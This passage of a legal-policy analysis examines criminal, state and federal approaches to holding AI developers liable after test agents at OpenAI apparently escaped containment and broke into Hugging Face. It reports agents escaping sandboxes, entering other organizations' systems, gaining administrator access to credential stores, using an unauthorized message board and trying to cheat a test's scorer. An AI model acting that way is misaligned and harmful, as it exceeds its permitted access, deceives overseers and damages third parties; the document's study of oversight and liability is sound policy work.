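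### Two developers and one incident

Suppose two developers each test a hacking agent. Each agent escapes through a previously unknown software flaw, enters a hospital supplier's network and causes $100 million in losses. No employee at either company intended the intrusion or knew about it while it was happening.

The first developer had tested its sandbox, assigned staff to monitor and stop the agents, investigated an earlier alert, and kept records of these steps. The second had switched off monitoring to save money, ignored three earlier escapes, and kept no records.

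| Design | Developer with documented safeguards | Developer without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Current federal hacking law | Probably not guilty, because no person intended the access | Probably not guilty, for the same reason |
| Attribution, with the agent treated as an employee | Guilty | Guilty |
| Attribution, with fault judged separately | Probably not guilty | Guilty if the repeated escapes support an inference of intent |
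| Failure to prevent harm | Not guilty if it proves its precautions were reasonable | Guilty |
| Florida's plan | Depends on the fault the statute requires | Guilty unless the statute requires an employee's intent |
| GUARD Act offenses | Not covered | Not covered |

Slabe's proposed offense separates the two developers most clearly. Because the company has to prove its defense, it has a strong reason to keep records of its safeguards. But a third developer that had good safeguards and kept no records of them would also be guilty.

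The choice of design can have little effect on deterrence. Suppose that the safeguards cost $12 million and reduce the chance of the incident from 20 percent to 2 percent. They prevent $18 million of expected harm, so a developer ought to buy them. The maximum federal fine is twice the loss, or $200 million. If half of such incidents led to a conviction and the maximum fine, a developer without safeguards would expect to pay 0.20 × 0.50 × $200 million, or $20 million. Under Slabe's offense, a careful developer would pay nothing, so the safeguards would save it $20 million in expected fines. If the law treated the agent as an employee, a careful developer would still expect to pay $2 million, so the safeguards would save it $18 million. Both savings exceed the $12 million cost, so the developer would buy the safeguards under either design.

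If only a quarter of the incidents led to a conviction, the savings would fall to $10 million under one rule and $9 million under the other, and fines alone would not persuade the company to spend $12 million under either. The main advantage of the precautions defense is therefore that it treats careful developers more fairly. Deterrence depends more on how often prosecutors win, though civil damages would also help deter companies.

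### The burden of proof

Slabe concedes that the crime he proposes is effectively a negligence offense with the burden of persuasion reversed, but he argues that the company should carry that burden because it has the evidence.

The Supreme Court lets legislatures make defendants prove some defenses. In *Patterson v. New York* (1977), it upheld a law that required a man charged with murder to prove extreme emotional disturbance to reduce the crime to manslaughter. But prosecutors first had to prove that he had intentionally killed someone, which was already a serious crime. Under Slabe's proposal, prosecutors would only have to prove that a company's system caused harm, which can happen even when the company is blameless. The Court warned in *Patterson* that legislatures can go only so far in turning elements of a crime into defenses, and a judge might find that this offense exceeds that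 limit.

Slabe cites *Dotterweich* and *Park* as American precedents for dividing act from fault in this way. They offer less support for his position on the burden of proof, because that burden returned to the government once Park had offered evidence for his defense. Congress could copy that rule. The company would have to produce its safety records and explain its precautions, and prosecutors would then have to prove that the precautions were unreasonable. This would still bring the evidence into court, but it would make convictions rarer.

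Congress could instead drop the defense and impose strict liability. Slabe accepts strict liability in civil suits and for regulatory breaches such as a missed reporting deadline. But he rejects it for serious crimes because convicting a company that did everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction is meant to express and could discourage useful work.

### Who decides what is reasonable

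A company can't be sure that its precautions are reasonable until a jury has judged them. Juries have long applied standards like "reasonable" and "grossly careless" in criminal cases, so this uncertainty alone doesn't make such a standard unworkable. Diamantis defends a flexible standard for his own rule, arguing that companies would arrange their affairs to avoid any precise test, which would also soon be out of date. But juries in drunk-driving or workplace cases know roughly how a careful driver or employer behaves, while few people know how a careful developer contains 1,200 agents.

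OpenAI's software store was taken over on July 5, and tests resumed two days later, after OpenAI had made fixes. A jury hearing a charge under Slabe's offense would find it hard to decide whether those fixes were enough. Most of the people qualified to advise the jury work for OpenAI or its competitors.

One standard the jury could use is industry custom, but if only a few companies do this work and all of them are lax, they would all meet it. A court can reject an industry's custom, as a federal appeals court did in *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 civil case, when it held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios even though few owners did. A criminal court would be more reluctant to condemn what a whole industry does. A developer's own published safety policy is a better standard, at least against a developer that breaks it, but companies could protect themselves by promising less.

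*Reasonable AI* (Diamantis, 2025) suggests a numerical standard for negligence. An AI system would be negligent if it caused injury at a higher rate than humans and AI systems doing the same activity, taken together, measured for instance by accidents per mile. This works for self-driving cars because people also drive, and driving happens millions of times a day. It would not work for testing a new model's hacking ability, where there is no comparable human activity and a single failure could cause most of the harm.

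Britain's 2023 Act requires the government to publish guidance on fraud prevention, so the question is not left to juries alone. The government published the guidance in November 2024, ten months before the offense took effect. It covers topics such as risk assessment, training and review, but following it does not guarantee acquittal. Companies also had decades of accounting and auditing practice to draw on in preventing fraud. The workplace-manslaughter laws that Slabe helped introduce in Australia likewise apply to employers who already have detailed safety duties.

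A failure-to-prevent offense could work without regulation in extreme cases, such as a developer that ignored repeated escapes by its models. Applying it to a company that took some precautions, but perhaps not enough, would require published standards. These could be official guidance on good practice rather than full regulation, with no agency checking whether companies follow it. Independent audits could supply some of the detail. But with guidance alone, the government would learn nothing about a company until after an accident, and would be no more likely to detect weak safeguards than it is now.

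Written standards can also make prosecution harder. Ford's compliance with federal rules helped it win an acquittal over the Pinto, and an AI developer that had followed outdated guidance would also point to its compliance. The British rule that compliance is only evidence reduces this risk but gives companies less certainty.

### Disclosure, politics and rare convictions

A new crime could make companies less willing to report their own accidents. Anthropic found its agents' three intrusions because it chose to search its old test records. Under Slabe's offense, if the harm met the threshold, that search would have given prosecutors proof of both elements. Skansen Interiors, a small London refurbishment company, discovered bribes and reported them to the authorities, but was still convicted in 2018 of the British offense of failing to prevent bribery. The judge imposed no punishment because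 the company was dormant and had no assets.

A company that never searched its records would have trouble proving due diligence, so the defense gives companies some incentive to search. That incentive disappears if managers expect nobody to discover the intrusion. Congress could strengthen the incentive by making prompt disclosure count toward the defense, or by making concealment a separate crime. But concealment is a crime only if there is a duty to disclose, and Slabe cites an analysis in which Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena found that the new state AI laws arguably did not require the Hugging Face break-in to be reported.

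Prosecutors would also have wide discretion over whom to charge. An offense that required only deployment and harm could eventually cover most large developers, so whom they charged would depend heavily on which companies officials disliked. This worry has some basis. Uthmeier announced his plan while running for office. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model for all lawful military purposes, President Trump barred federal agencies from contracting with the company, and the defense secretary ordered the Pentagon to label it a supply-chain risk. Reason describes these steps as retaliation. Officials willing to use contracts this way might also use a loosely worded criminal law.

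Prosecutors could choose targets for political reasons under any criminal law, and juries and judges give a company more protection than it has when it loses a government contract. Congress could reduce the risk by requiring a referral from an expert agency before prosecutors bring charges, or by defining the covered harms narrowly. A defense for companies that took precautions helps only if the company can afford the trial and is willing to have its safety practices examined in public.

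Slabe admits that offenses like the one he proposes "rarely produce convictions" and says their purpose is to change how an industry behaves. Britain's record partly supports him. Its tax authority brought the first charge under the 2017 tax-evasion offense only in 2025, but a House of Lords committee that reviewed the bribery law in 2019 considered the failure-to-prevent offense particularly effective in getting companies to act ethically. The committee relied mainly on testimony from lawyers, officials and businesses, and it did not measure how much bribery the law had prevented. Companies had also received official guidance on what to do, which could explain some of the improvement, so a law that copied only the offense might achieve less.

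## State statutes and civil suits, 2025 to November 2026

California passed the first American law on frontier developers, Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025. A year earlier, he had vetoed SB 1047, which would have imposed testing and safety duties, and had asked a group of experts to study the subject instead (Jenner & Block, *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps*, 2025). SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish their plans and report accidents. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, but only California's was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. California relied on much older law when it sued OpenAI over the break-in.

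### The three frontier laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Large developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they decide whether a model has dangerous abilities, what they do about those abilities, how they protect the model's weights, and how they manage the risks of models they use internally.

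Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and legislators amended it in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
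| Who is covered | Developers above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those above $500 million in revenue | Much the same, since the amendments | Much the same |
| Safety plans | Large developers publish a framework, follow it and review it every year | Much the same | Much the same |
| Incident reports | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; to a suitable authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | To the state within 72 hours | To the emergency agency and the attorney general within 72 hours; to police or a safety agency within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
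| Independent audits | None | None | Every year for large developers, from January 1, 2028 |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Private suits | Employees can sue over retaliation | The act rules them out | The act rules them out |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |

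The Illinois audits go furthest. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists requirements for the auditor's competence, conflict-of-interest screening and publication of the report. But the auditor checks whether a developer follows its own framework, and the laws specify which subjects a framework must cover without setting a minimum level of safety. If a company promised only a weekly review of its test agents' activity, an auditor could confirm that the reviews took place but would have no grounds to object that they were far too infrequent.

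Employees may give the state more information than auditors do. SB 53 prohibits developers from punishing employees who report a serious danger to the attorney general or a federal authority, and it requires large developers to let employees report anonymously inside the company. Illinois also requires monthly updates for the employee who reported and quarterly summaries for directors. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

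SB 53 requires little public disclosure about models that a company uses only internally. A developer must publish a report on a new model when it makes the model available to a third party for uses other than development or evaluation. OpenAI never meant to release the research model that carried out most of the July attack, so it did not have to publish a report on it. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. The act exempts those summaries from California's public-records law, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI had warned the state about this kind of danger.

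California legislators have also considered bills on outside checks of AI. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the attorney general approve private organizations to certify AI models and would give certified developers some protection against injury suits. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enroll with a state agency and follow rules of conduct.

### Whether OpenAI had to report the break-in

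In a July 2026 analysis for Lawfare, a publication on national security law, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena concluded that state law arguably did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face intrusion. New York's and Illinois's 72-hour deadlines had not taken effect, so the answer depended on California's four-part definition of a "critical safety incident".

| Kind of incident under SB 53 | What happened in July 2026 | Reportable? |
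|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury | No reported death or injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk materializes and does harm | An autonomous cyberattack, with no reported losses near $1 billion | Probably not |
| The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody reported an injury | No |
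| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents used an improvised message board and tried to fool the test's scorer | Arguable |

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have behaved in one of three ways, and two of them, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and escaping the developer's control, describe the July attack well. But the attack caused less harm than the thresholds require. California could argue that a catastrophic risk "materializes" whenever such an attack happens, even if the damage is small, but that reading strains the text because the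 act defines the risk as one of very large loss.

The fourth definition gives the state its best argument. METR found that the agents were trying to cheat the scorer, and cheating is a form of deception. OpenAI could answer that a scorer measures performance and isn't a safety control, and that using an unauthorized message board is disobedient but not deceptive. The exception for tests probably would not protect the company, because it designed the test to elicit hacking, not deception of its own staff. A court would also have to decide whether the episode showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", a phrase that no court seems to have interpreted. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", which would help the state.

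The state would also have to show that training the model took more than 10^26 operations. OpenAI has not published the number, but its most capable research model very likely meets the threshold.

A duty to report the July attack would have changed little. OpenAI discovered its role on July 20 and announced it the next day, while SB 53 would have given it until August 4 to report. The lack of such a duty matters more for incidents that nobody outside the company notices. The incidents in May and early July could have warned an outside authority before the attack, but they injured nobody, so they would be reportable only under the provision on deception.

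Air-safety rules cover such near misses. The National Transportation Safety Board requires aircraft operators to immediately report a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls, even if no one is hurt. California could similarly delete the injury requirement from its provision on loss of control. That change alone, however, might bring the Office of Emergency Services more reports than it could read. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) mentions an Axios report of tens of thousands of incidents under investigation at OpenAI and Anthropic. A narrower rule might require a report only when a model enters another organization's computers without permission or disables the systems that monitor it.

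Even without a reportable incident, California could use SB 53 to seek up to $1 million for a violation of OpenAI's own framework, or for a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk not made in good faith. Both claims depend on what OpenAI had promised, so a vaguer framework would have left it less exposed to penalties.

### Florida's suit

Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier sued OpenAI on June 1, 2026, while the state's criminal investigation continued. The suit includes claims under Florida's consumer-protection statute and for negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. According to PPC Land (2026), the complaint has ten counts and names five OpenAI companies and Sam Altman. In its announcement, Uthmeier's office accused OpenAI and Altman of putting speed and profit before safety and disregarding repeated warnings from experts inside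 and outside the company.

These claims avoid the hardest parts of the possible criminal case. Florida does not have to show that anyone at OpenAI wanted a crime to happen, and it can win the consumer claims on misleading statements about ChatGPT's safety without proving that the chatbot caused a death. The consumer statute allows up to $10,000 for each willful violation, but a violation counts as willful if the company should have known that its conduct was deceptive or unfair. At the maximum penalty, 100,000 violations would cost $1 billion. The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman* reports that Uthmeier has threatened penalties in the billions, and calls the combination of product liability and nuisance claims unusual.

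In its first months, the case was partly a dispute over which court should hear it. *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reported in September that a federal judge in Fort Pierce had returned it to the state court in Highlands County. The ruling was a procedural victory for Florida and did not decide anything about ChatGPT.

On September 28, Uthmeier asked the Highlands County court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails while the case continued. According to Stan, the motion would also keep minors off ChatGPT, restrict the collection of data from children under 13, and stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations to hold users' attention. Altman had recently agreed with calls to slow the pace of frontier development, and Uthmeier's lawyers described this as asking the government to impose restraints.

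The requests about children and advertising fit a consumer-protection case well, because they concern how OpenAI sells a product to people in Florida. The request about new models is much harder to justify, because a company does not deceive or injure a Florida consumer merely by training a model that nobody can use yet. To fill this gap, the motion cites the Hugging Face break-in and other intrusions by agents, but Florida built its original case around a chatbot. Florida's court rules also require an injunction to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail, so a judge would have to decide who counts as independent, which guardrails a model needs, and when an updated model becomes a new one. The legislatures of California, New York and Illinois all declined to specify such guardrails, even though they had more expert advice than a single trial court is likely to get.

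### The investigations and the eight October suits

Other states began by demanding documents. On June 12, New York subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation by 42 attorneys general. Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, reports that New York asked for records on advertising, user engagement, health data, minors and older people, and the company's policies and models. OpenAI, which had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing a few days before, said it would cooperate. Alabama issued its own subpoena after the July break-in. In August, another coalition of attorneys general asked the company to explain the incident, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

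Eight states then sued OpenAI on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They accuse the company of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety and of creating a public nuisance by endangering residents' health. Each state filed in its own courts. Kris Kobach, the Kansas attorney general, said of federal legislation that "we are not going to hold our breath", according to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. OpenAI replied that it had added protections for young users and would keep improving them. It also offered to work with states on "realistic" policies for the whole industry, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026).

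Kobach is a Republican, as are most of the eight, so the White House's opposition to state AI laws has not stopped officials of its own party from bringing these suits. General consumer law may also be a safer basis for the suits than an AI statute, because the president's 2025 order told the Justice Department to challenge state laws on AI, and a ban on deceptive business practices covers businesses of all kinds.

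One of the states' demands goes well beyond consumer protection. According to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026), which cites Reuters, they want to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. Researchers have no accepted test for such alignment. An order with that wording could ban this research completely, or have almost no effect if the judge accepted OpenAI's own assurance. A legislature could at least hold hearings on how far the restriction should go and revise its decision later.

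With Florida and California, ten states have cases against OpenAI in ten court systems. Judges could issue different orders about the same chatbot, and OpenAI would have to satisfy the strictest order or build separate versions. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided the merits of any of these cases. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) still described the October claims as allegations on December 4.

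### California's suit over the agents

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in in September and sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group on November 16. The suit alleges public nuisance and violations of the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. In the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

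Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents when he sued. IBTimes UK cautions that losing control of an agent does not necessarily mean that an attack succeeded. An agent that reached a forbidden website, for example, may have done no harm.

Some of the other incidents sound more serious. According to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026), the state alleges that agents entered RubyGems, a code repository, took data from Australian government websites, and gained administrator access to the system that stores OpenAI's own passwords and keys. OpenAI has warned dozens of organizations that its agents got into their systems, and some agents allegedly reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses. These incidents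 would help Bonta show that the harm extended beyond one software company, which had already forgiven OpenAI.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told NPR (*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026) that the state seemed to be singling out the company for a problem all the major AI developers have found. He said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general. OpenAI also points to its technical report, the independent investigation it commissioned, and its warnings to the affected organizations.

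The complaint that OpenAI was singled out is a poor legal defense. Other companies' violations would not excuse its own, and if every large developer knew about the problem, Bonta can more easily prove that OpenAI should have foreseen it. The complaint is a much stronger objection to making policy by lawsuit, because an order against OpenAI would not restrict testing at Anthropic and Meta, which have reported similar intrusions.

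The two sides also disagree about OpenAI's cooperation. Bonta subpoenaed the company in September and alleges that it answered with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). He also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. If Bonta is right about the subpoena, the state sued without most of the evidence. The suit may then be its best way to get that evidence, because judges can order a party to hand over documents and punish a refusal.

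#### The nuisance claim

A public nuisance is a condition, such as a polluted river or a blocked road, that interferes with the health, safety or comfort of a considerable number of people. Courts disagree about how far the doctrine extends beyond these traditional examples. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld a nuisance verdict against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous, and the companies later settled for $305 million. In 2021, Oklahoma's supreme court refused to extend the doctrine to opioid marketing and overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson.

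OpenAI's tests fit the traditional idea better than paint or pills do. Paint companies lost control of their product once they sold it, whereas OpenAI ran the agents on its own systems and could shut them down, much as a factory owner can shut down a plant that is leaking chemicals into a neighbor's well. Bonta still has to show that the danger reaches a considerable number of people. He cites possible attacks on hospitals, banks and power grids, but a judge may want evidence that such attacks are likely.

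#### The money and the injunction

The Unfair Competition Law allows a civil penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation, and California wants it from both defendants. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the maximum would be

80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000.

This is trivial for a company valued at $852 billion before its planned listing. It is also far below the penalties possible under SB 53. If the act had required OpenAI to report each of the 53 undisclosed incidents, and the company had reported none to the state, the maximum would have been $53 million.

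But courts do not have to count incidents, because the law does not define a violation. Judges have sometimes counted the misleading messages a company sent or the people it deceived. In a case about pelvic implants, a California trial court counted individual brochures and other communications by Johnson & Johnson, and in 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties at $1,250 per violation. If a judge found that OpenAI had misled a million Californians about its safety practices and treated each person as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 billion per defendant. That method works for the claim that OpenAI deceived the public, but less well for the claim that it ran careless tests, where the number of readers is irrelevant.

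California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the conduct (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The profits may be hard to calculate, because a failed experiment on an unreleased model earned no revenue. The state could try to measure what OpenAI saved by spending too little on monitoring, as federal prosecutors measured what Boeing saved on pilot training.

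The injunction may matter more than all of these sums. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that it would force OpenAI to monitor its agents and secure its test environments. OpenAI says it has already strengthened both, so the order might require little new work at first. But if OpenAI later quietly weakened those safeguards in a race with a competitor, it would be breaking a court order and could face further penalties and contempt proceedings. If Bonta proves his allegation that an agent ran for two hours after OpenAI's systems detected its escape on September 20, he will have a good reason to ask for specific terms, such as an automatic shutdown.

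Bonta also has to consider the state's own interests. The Los Angeles Times reports that AI companies attracted $366 billion in venture capital to California in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. His willingness to sue anyway suggests independence, but a later attorney general might decide differently, and no law would require that person to continue.

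### The LASST suit and AB 316

Seven weeks earlier, on September 29, the New York nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) had sued OpenAI, seeking a court order to keep the company's agents out of other people's systems. The suit does not ask for damages. CNBC described it as apparently the first public attempt to hold a developer liable for harm by its own rogue systems (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

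LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer-crime statute, but it sues under the Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil suits over violations of almost any other law. A private plaintiff can use that law only if it lost money or property because of the practice it challenges. LASST says it had to divert staff and funds to deal with the hack. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's supreme court accepted this kind of loss from a doctors' group that had spent staff time countering an insurer's policy, as long as the spending was not just preparation for the lawsuit. That ruling makes LASST's right to sue more plausible, though it must still show what it spent and why the hack made the spending necessary.

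The group also relies on AB 316, a California law in force since January 1, 2026. In civil cases about harm by an AI system, the law bars a defendant that developed, modified or used the system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI has described the July attack as dangerous actions "that no human directed", but under AB 316 that alone cannot excuse the company.

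AB 316 bars a defense but does not create a new ground for a lawsuit. The defendant can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm, that something else caused it, or that another party was at fault, and the plaintiff still has to prove every element of the claim. This is a problem for LASST because the main offenses in the computer-crime statute require someone to have knowingly accessed a computer. If OpenAI answers that no employee knew about the intrusion, it is denying an element of the claim, not raising the defense that AB 316 bars. LASST could respond that the legislature meant to stop developers from avoiding liability by blaming their software, and that OpenAI's answer does the same thing in different words. A judge could accept that argument, but AB 316 does not specify whose knowledge counts.

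The law should help more in an ordinary negligence case, where a plaintiff needs to prove only that OpenAI's carelessness led to the harm. Hugging Face could bring such a case, but it isn't a party to LASST's suit and doesn't seem to want to sue.

### How far civil suits can go

California can win by showing, to the lower civil standard of proof, that OpenAI's practices were unfair or that its statements were likely to mislead. It does not have to prove intentional access, the element on which a federal hacking charge would probably fail. The same difference helps Florida, which can sue over ChatGPT's marketing while its criminal investigators look for evidence of what anyone at OpenAI knew. Civil enforcement can also begin sooner. California sued four months after the attack and immediately asked for changes to OpenAI's testing, whereas a criminal court could impose conditions only after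 a conviction or a deal.

A civil suit cannot easily give other companies a standard to follow. A court might decide that OpenAI's monitoring in July was inadequate without deciding how much monitoring would have been enough, and other developers would have to guess whether their own was sufficient. If the case settled, as many consumer cases do, they might not even learn whether OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate. Criminal verdicts have the same defect, since a jury announces only whether the defendant is guilty.

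Attorneys general do not routinely inspect laboratories either. Jenner & Block reported that Bonta announced plans in 2025 to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", who would make it harder for a company to overwhelm the state with documents that no state employee understands. But they would work on cases, which normally begin after something has gone wrong. SB 53 gives state officials no right to visit a developer and examine the environment in which it tests its agents. A court could grant access to OpenAI's records in a lawsuit, but the access would end with the lawsuit and would not extend to Google or Anthropic. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 are the closest thing to regular inspection in any of the three states, and private firms will carry them out.

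A state's laws and lawsuits can also protect people in other states. Several of the largest developers have their headquarters in California, so an order about how OpenAI tests its models in San Francisco would protect people everywhere. Companies will also rarely offer different chatbots in different states. But a state court has jurisdiction over an out-of-state developer only if the company or its conduct has enough connection with the state, and 40 states have not sued OpenAI. If a frontier developer operated mainly in a state whose attorney general had no interest in AI harms, other states could protect their own residents from its products but might struggle to control its internal tests.

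States have overcome this problem once before by acting together. In November 1998, 46 of them settled with the four largest cigarette companies, which agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and to stop using billboards and cartoon characters to sell cigarettes. The terms applied across the country, and the litigation made millions of pages of internal documents public. The 42 attorneys general investigating OpenAI could seek a similar settlement. But the tobacco cases took more than four years, the states had enormous medical costs to claim for, and the companies had an obvious reason to end dozens of suits at once. The settlement also mainly restricted advertising and gave no one authority over what went into a cigarette. Congress did not give the Food and Drug Administration that authority until 2009.

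## Federal bills on frontier AI, June to December 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed federal rules for all frontier AI developers. They published a draft in June 2026 and introduced a shorter bill in July. In November, Trahan proposed that the bill leave stronger state laws in force, but Obernolte had not agreed by the end of the month.

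### The June draft

Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act on June 4 as a discussion draft, which members circulate for comment before introducing a bill. The draft is 269 pages long and has separate titles on frontier AI, the workforce, cybersecurity and research, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). It would have required frontier developers to disclose information about their models, undergo a form of outside audit and refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers. Developers would also have had to report serious incidents within 15 days, the deadline California already used. The draft would not have given any official the power to stop a model.

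The draft would also have blocked many state laws on AI development for three years, and this provision drew most of the opposition. The House Democratic Commission on AI rejected the draft within hours. On June 16, 203 legislators from 42 states wrote that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize" the provision in court, according to Broadband Breakfast. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The White House, by contrast, had been skeptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

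### Who the FRONTIER Act covers

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. They dropped the titles on the workforce, cybersecurity and research, and made the frontier rules stricter in several places.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same compute threshold as the state laws, 10^26 operations, and adds duties as a company's revenue and AI spending grow. Companies in each tier also have the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

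| Tier | Test | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a yearly auditor; report on the risks of internal use; register |
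| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in the past 36 months | Hire a licensed organization to assess its safety continuously |

The June draft relied on revenue alone, so a well-funded company that had nothing to sell yet could have trained a frontier model without having any of these duties. The July bill closes that gap, but it doesn't let officials lower the thresholds, only raise them. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computation, the law would not cover those models until Congress amended it.

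A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules, license the assessors and receive the reports. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary without a Senate vote. The bill sets no fixed term and appropriates no money for the office, although fees from large developers would pay for the registry.

### Safety frameworks and audits

A large developer would have to publish a framework that explains how it identifies and addresses catastrophic risks and how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally. The bill takes its definition of catastrophic risk from California's law, including its thresholds of 50 people killed or seriously injured or $1 billion in damage. The most important difference from the state laws is that the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for these frameworks. Developers could then no longer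 comply by writing a framework with weak commitments and following it.

Each year, the auditor would check whether the developer follows its framework, much as Illinois's auditors will. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay could not depend on the result.

The largest developers would also need an independent verification organization to judge whether the framework is good enough. The organization would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would report at least every six months to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. It would lose its license if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

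The standard for that judgment is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. No state has adopted a similar standard. It is very loose because the bill does not explain how to weigh, for example, faster drug discovery against a one-in-a-thousand chance of a pandemic, or whether it matters that the people who benefit are different from the people at risk. Two competent organizations could examine the same model and disagree. A developer would have a reason to hire the more permissive one, though the licensing rules are meant to limit this.

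A developer that received a negative assessment would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do in response, and the verifier would then give an opinion on whether that was adequate. The bill sets a penalty for failing to respond, but not for responding that nothing will change. Regulations might require corrective action in some cases. Otherwise, the main consequence of refusing to make changes would be a critical opinion, which would go to the Under Secretary and appear, with redactions, on the developer's website.

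### Incident reports

The July bill shortened the deadline for reporting a serious incident from 15 days to 72 hours. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

The change in what counts as an incident matters more. California requires a report on a loss of control only if someone dies or is hurt. The FRONTIER Act requires one for any "loss of control" of a frontier model, so OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the Hugging Face break-in if the model exceeded the compute threshold. If the earlier takeover of OpenAI's software store, which staff discovered on July 5, also counted as a loss of control, a report would have been due by July 8, three days before the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems. But the bill does not define "loss of control", and OpenAI could have argued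 that agents still inside its own network were under its control.

The 72 hours would start when the developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. A company could not delay the deadline simply because nobody on its staff had concluded from those facts that there was an incident. This standard avoids much of the difficulty prosecutors would have in proving what OpenAI's employees knew.

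A report would not guarantee a response. The Under Secretary would have to review each report, but with no deadline, and would have no power to subpoena documents or question employees. For the largest developers, the Under Secretary could partly make up for the lack of those powers by ordering an extra assessment by a verifier. For other developers, the government would depend heavily on what the company chose to include in its report.

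### The power to stop a model

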